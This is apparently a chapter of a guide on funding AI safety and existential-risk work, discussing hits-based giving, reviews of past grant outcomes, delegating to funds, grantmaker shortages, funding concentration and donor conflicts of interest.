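Karnofsky set out a different approach, called hits-based giving, for Open Philanthropy in 2016. He was willing to support work that was more than 90 per cent likely to fail, because he suspected that a few enormous successes account for much of the good that philanthropy does. One of his examples was Katharine McCormick, who according to one historian was the only funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill.

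He therefore rejected several rules that most people would call prudent. A grantmaker looking for hits shouldn't require strong evidence, defer to experts, avoid controversy, or expect to justify every grant fully in writing. He argued that any rule that would have excluded the greatest past successes would probably exclude the next one too. He also worried that staff would avoid good grants that were hard to explain, so once the decision-makers had approved the basic idea, other people wrote the public explanation.

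The list above still applies, because Karnofsky gave up only the aim of convincing everyone. He still wanted readers to know the main pros and cons, the key premises, the process, and what they could do to reach a confident view of their own. Hits-based giving is also consistent with maximising expected value. Karnofsky considered a grant that was certain to prevent 500 deaths exactly as good as one with a 10 per cent chance of preventing 5,000. A grant to the new body in the worked example would be an ordinary hits-based grant.

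A donor who makes an explicit estimate relies on its inputs, which other people can check one at a time. For example, if the donor makes 20 forecasts at 70 per cent, about 14 should come true. Karnofsky's ideal grant relied instead on a trusted specialist who was very excited about someone whose approach few others appreciated. The only way to check the specialist's judgement is to look at what their grants achieve, which takes much longer.

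A long run of failures counts against a grantmaker, even one who predicted most of them. Suppose a good grantmaker finds a hit with one grant in ten, and a poor one with one in fifty. The chance that twenty grants in a row will all fail is about 12 per cent for the good grantmaker and 67 per cent for the poor one. After twenty failures, a funder who started with even odds should be 85 per cent confident that the grantmaker is poor. After only ten, the figure is 70 per cent.

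Existential risk makes this harder because nobody can observe the hits. A funder can only count earlier steps, and it has to choose which ones to count before the results are in. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, a later version of the 2016 essay, is stricter about this than the original. Coefficient won't fund a project unless it is sure what success would look like, and its staff forecast each grant's chance of success and track the results. It also suspects that it overestimates more often than it underestimates, and accepts that this can be a practical reason to prefer safer grants.

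Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2025) discusses what a decade of grants has taught the funder about early bets. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, has pointed to MATS, which began as a students' side project with five fellows and a $250,000 grant in 2019 and has since become large. The letter also names some disappointments. The funder's work on gene drives (genetic changes that spread through a wild population) against malaria had not yet saved any lives, and after COVID-19 most of the pandemic funding its grantees campaigned for never came. But a funder choosing its own examples can always find good ones, so outsiders would also need to see the other small grants of 2019 to judge the approach.

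A few large failures can also cancel many hits. Twenty grants that each have a 10 per cent chance of producing ten units of good should produce 20 units on average, and one grant that does 20 units of harm would offset all of it. Karnofsky did tell grantmakers to consider the worst plausible case as well as the best. A commenter on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* thought the OpenAI grant looked "fairly terrible" in hindsight and asked for public reflection on what had gone wrong. Such reflection would be a fair test of a hits-based funder, because the grants it least wants to discuss are the most likely to show whether it can distinguish bold ideas from bad ones.

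A hits-based funder can also use explicit estimates to check its work as a whole. Coefficient Giving once compared about $200 million of its grants for American policy and scientific research with simpler ways of helping people alive today. By its own very rough calculations, many of the grants did more good per dollar than giving cash to very poor people, but relatively few beat the best health charities. The comparison did not measure existential risk, but it shows that a funder can make risky grants and still check whether they do more good than safer options.

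### What happened to earlier grants?

In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, Wildeford (2016) offered $1,500 for a study answering that question. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) looked up what had become of grants from one fund and was surprised that neither the fund nor a large donor had already done so.

The Long-Term Future Fund mostly makes small grants to people and projects that aim to improve the long-run future. Sempere reviewed two grant rounds from 2018 and 2019, searched for each recipient online, and judged the results against what he thought the fund could have expected.

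| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Sempere described this as a success rate of 30 to 40 per cent, which he found disappointing but possibly right for a fund that takes risks. The rate in his table is slightly higher. Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48 per cent, did at least as well as expected, and they received 41 per cent of the money. If all six of the unknown projects had gone well, the share of grants would be 74 per cent. Sempere at first assumed that projects he couldn't find had failed, but when he followed up on some, several had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

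The two evaluations Sempere published show how much judgement the labels involve. Robert Miles received $39,000 for his videos on AI safety, and the average audience for a new one rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere put the cost at 7 cents a view, or perhaps 30 cents after allowing for Miles's other income. He called the grant more successful than expected, though he didn't know whether the videos had produced any researchers or donors. A community centre in Moscow received $50,000, survived, and became financially independent. He called that grant as successful as expected, although his information came mostly from the centre's organiser and the case for the centre's importance was much the same as before.

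The study has limits. Sempere left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest, and kept most of his evaluations private to avoid hurting people who had taken a reasonable risk. One round was also unusual. According to EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019), the fund gave $875,150 to 21 recipients after an unexpected donation of about $715,000 led it to reopen applications for two weeks. Commenters told Sempere that the fund had changed a good deal by 2021.

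Even so, a few days of searching gave donors a base rate they hadn't had. A grantmaker who predicts that 90 per cent of small speculative grants will meet expectations should explain why those grants will do so much better than these. Sempere also found that people who had already done the kind of work they applied for seemed to do significantly better, which supports the usual emphasis on track record. But he recognised that this emphasis favours people who can afford to work unpaid at first.

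Funders could make these checks more useful by recording, when they make each grant, what they expect to exist in two years. Later reviewers would then not have to guess what "as expected" meant. Funders could also follow a few rejected applicants, which would help show whether the fund's money had made the difference.

### Should donors delegate to a fund?

Dickens spent 28 to 56 hours on his reviews to decide where to donate $40,000. Someone with $500 to give would waste their time doing the same. They can instead give to a fund whose grantmakers choose the recipients on behalf of many donors.

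Giving What We Can's *Reducing global catastrophic risks* recommends funds over individual organisations in every area, and especially in this one, because the field changes quickly and results are hard to measure. Fund specialists can also read unpublished plans and talk to other funders. These are good reasons to use a fund as long as the donor can tell which specialists to trust. But if nobody can observe whether a charity lowers the risk, a fund's record can't show whether its specialists choose well.

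Giving What We Can has tried evaluating the evaluators. In *Evaluation report — Longview’s Emerging Challenges Fund*, Townsend (2023) compared that fund with the Long-Term Future Fund. He thought Longview Philanthropy had a sound process, a wide network and clear theories of change for its grants, but he found no clear reason to think an extra dollar would do more good at one fund than the other. Giving What We Can therefore planned to split its own fund's budget equally between them.

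The report acknowledges its weaknesses. The researchers had about ten working days for each fund and no deep expertise in the subject. They saw only one grant that Longview had investigated thoroughly and then declined, which is a serious gap, because a fund that approves everything can have a process that looks just as good on paper. Giving What We Can had also started the Longview fund in 2022, and wrote the fund's publicity until partway through the evaluation. A tie after ten days' work shows that the researchers couldn't tell which fund was better, which is a much weaker finding than that the funds are equally good. Besides its own fund, Giving What We Can now recommends only Longview's.

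Townsend also had to decide what a donation to the fund would really pay for. Many of its grants go to projects that another funder, such as a wealthy donor Longview advises, would otherwise have supported, so he looked at Longview's other grants too.

Delegating also means accepting the grantmakers' view of what matters. In 2024 Dickens looked for someone to defer to and found that most grantmakers favoured technical research. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, recommended policy organisations, but its seven choices included his three least favourite. By 2025 he was even surer that he had been right to decide for himself, because he thought a large minority of people in AI safety were predictably making things worse. He trusted the Survival and Flourishing Fund most. It lists grantees that could use more money but doesn't make recommendations for individual donors.

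A donor can roughly calculate whether a disagreement like this should rule out a fund. Suppose the donor's own choice is worth 1 unit per dollar, while the fund's skilled grantmakers achieve 2 units per dollar with the kinds of grants the donor believes in and 0.2 with the rest. The donor should delegate if more than about 44 per cent of the fund's money goes to the kinds they believe in. They can estimate that share in an hour by reading the list of past grants.

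A donor who delegates to a fund still needs to justify the choice of fund. Most of the list applies unchanged, but the fund should be compared with other funds and with the donor's own best guess about where to give. The evidence should include some grants that failed.

### The shortage of grantmakers

Funds need enough people to look carefully at their options. In May 2026 Muehlhauser, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving who had previously run the Singularity Institute, argued in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that funds had too few. Coefficient expected to give around $1 billion for AI that year from its main funder, Good Ventures. He thought a new grantmaker would direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that without that hire the money would usually sit in an account for another year.

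He was advertising jobs, so some scepticism is reasonable. Marcus Abramovitch objected that, by his estimate, about 1,400 people worked on AI safety and 50 worked on making grants to them, or only 28 people per grantmaker. Many of those people worked for companies or governments and didn't need grants. One of Coefficient's grantmakers replied that the slow part was finding people who could start something new, which doesn't depend on how many people already work in the field. Abramovitch answered that if money was plentiful and good projects were scarce, perhaps some grantmakers should run projects instead.

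If those 50 grantmakers placed $1 billion a year between them, each would place $20 million, or roughly $12,000 per working hour. Dickens placed about $1,000 per hour of review. He knew less than a professional, but he spent about twelve times as long on each dollar.

The writer Scott Alexander pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires people temporarily, sometimes including him, to direct millions of dollars after a month or two of work. If this does good, he couldn't see why Coefficient needed rare experts, and if it does harm, he thought the fund should stop. He named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million. Muehlhauser replied that an organisation Coefficient likes may still lack money because it wants other funders, because the work it would do with more money falls below Coefficient's standard, or because nobody has had time to look at it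 again. He added that the new staff would spend most of their time on strategy and finding founders.

Another commenter asked why Coefficient didn't investigate less. Suppose a team can make ten quick grants worth 1 unit each, or five careful ones worth 1.2. The quick grants produce 10 units and the careful ones 6, so the quick grants are better if the rest of the money would otherwise go unspent. That advantage disappears if a quick check lets through one grant that does 4 units of harm. Investigating less therefore makes sense when renewing a harmless training course, but much less sense when funding a laboratory or a company that builds AI. Julian Hazell, a former Coefficient grantmaker, thought standards had already fallen over the previous year.

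The shortage changes what a small donor should infer when the large funders haven't supported a project. Karnofsky warned in 2016 that projects which look exciting but have no funders may have been turned down for good reasons. Suppose half of all proposals that look promising are good, and each of two large funders independently accepts 80 per cent of the good ones and 20 per cent of the bad ones. If both have rejected a proposal, the chance that it is good falls from 50 per cent to about 6 per cent. If neither has read it, the chance is still 50 per cent. So a donor should ask an applicant which funders have considered the proposal and what they said. When funders have long queues, it is more likely that none of them has read it.

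In 2025, drawing on two rounds of advising the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Zvi warned donors not to think only on the margin. A donor who supports only what earlier funders left unfunded will get many projects those funders rejected. And if every donor assumes that others will pay for an excellent organisation, its director may spend half the year raising money. He also told readers that they don't need his approval to support something he left out, especially if it is obscure. A donor who knows a little-known researcher's work well may have better evidence about it than any of the funders.

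### One large funder and donors from AI companies

Early in 2025 Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours pointed out that more than half of philanthropic funding for AI safety came from Good Ventures, through what is now Coefficient Giving. Many organisations got about 80 per cent of their budgets from it. He noted that Good Ventures had recently stopped funding several kinds of work, including many Republican-leaning think tanks and groups linked to the rationalist community, such as MIRI. (Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune is behind Good Ventures, has since supported MIRI again.)

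Each of those decisions may have been right, but when one funder supplies most of the money, its mistakes affect the whole field. If the only funder wrongly rejects 20 per cent of good approaches, those approaches get nothing. With three equally fallible funders who judge independently, fewer than 1 per cent would get nothing. Funders who share friends and assumptions will make many of the same mistakes, so the benefit of adding two more is smaller. A private donor adds most by judging separately rather than copying the largest funder's list.

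New money is coming from people who have worked at AI companies. In *my 2025 donations so far* (2025), a donor describes selling some OpenAI shares for the first time and giving away about $460,000, including $100,000 of Manifund's money. They had stopped thinking of themselves as giving on behalf of the AI safety community, and now chose things they personally found unusually exciting. A concentrated field needs this kind of independent judgement, but this donor has been paid by a company whose risks the field is trying to reduce.

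The financial conflict from a single gift is often smaller than it looks. Suppose a donor still owns $5 million of shares, and a gift to a campaign adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a law that would halve their value. The donor's expected loss is $2,500, which shouldn't trouble someone who is already giving away $50,000. But a founder with $5 billion of shares would expect to lose $2.5 million from the same gift.

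Friendship and loyalty may matter more. People who have spent years at a company tend to believe in what it does, and their friends still work there. They may sincerely prefer research that helps the company to campaigns that would restrict it. A charity that expects most of its income from Anthropic's staff has a conflict of interest too. It has a reason to want the share price to rise and to keep its criticism of the company quiet, even if no donor asks it to.

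Karnofsky argued in 2016 that a hits-based funder shouldn't try too hard to avoid conflicts of interest, because the people who best understand a neglected subject are often friends. If he had asked his own friends to stay out of decisions, he would have lost some of the advice he valued most. He wanted staff to tell whoever made the decision about their connections, look for opposing views, and consult colleagues who had no ties to the applicant. These are sensible safeguards, but outsiders can't see whether staff follow them. In August 2017 Open Philanthropy stopped writing publicly about personal relationships with the organisations it supported. Under that practice, readers would not have learned of Karnofsky's personal ties to OpenAI's staff.

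Dickens took the opposite approach in 2024. He was reluctant to trust the people who distribute budgets from Manifund, partly because three of the six were current or former employees of AI companies. A donor who rules out such people loses some well-informed advice, and in a field this small may exclude most of the people who understand the technology. A less drastic option is to hear their advice but let someone without shares or friends at the company make the final decision. Donors who own shares can also sell them before choosing, which removes the financial conflict but not the one created by friendships.
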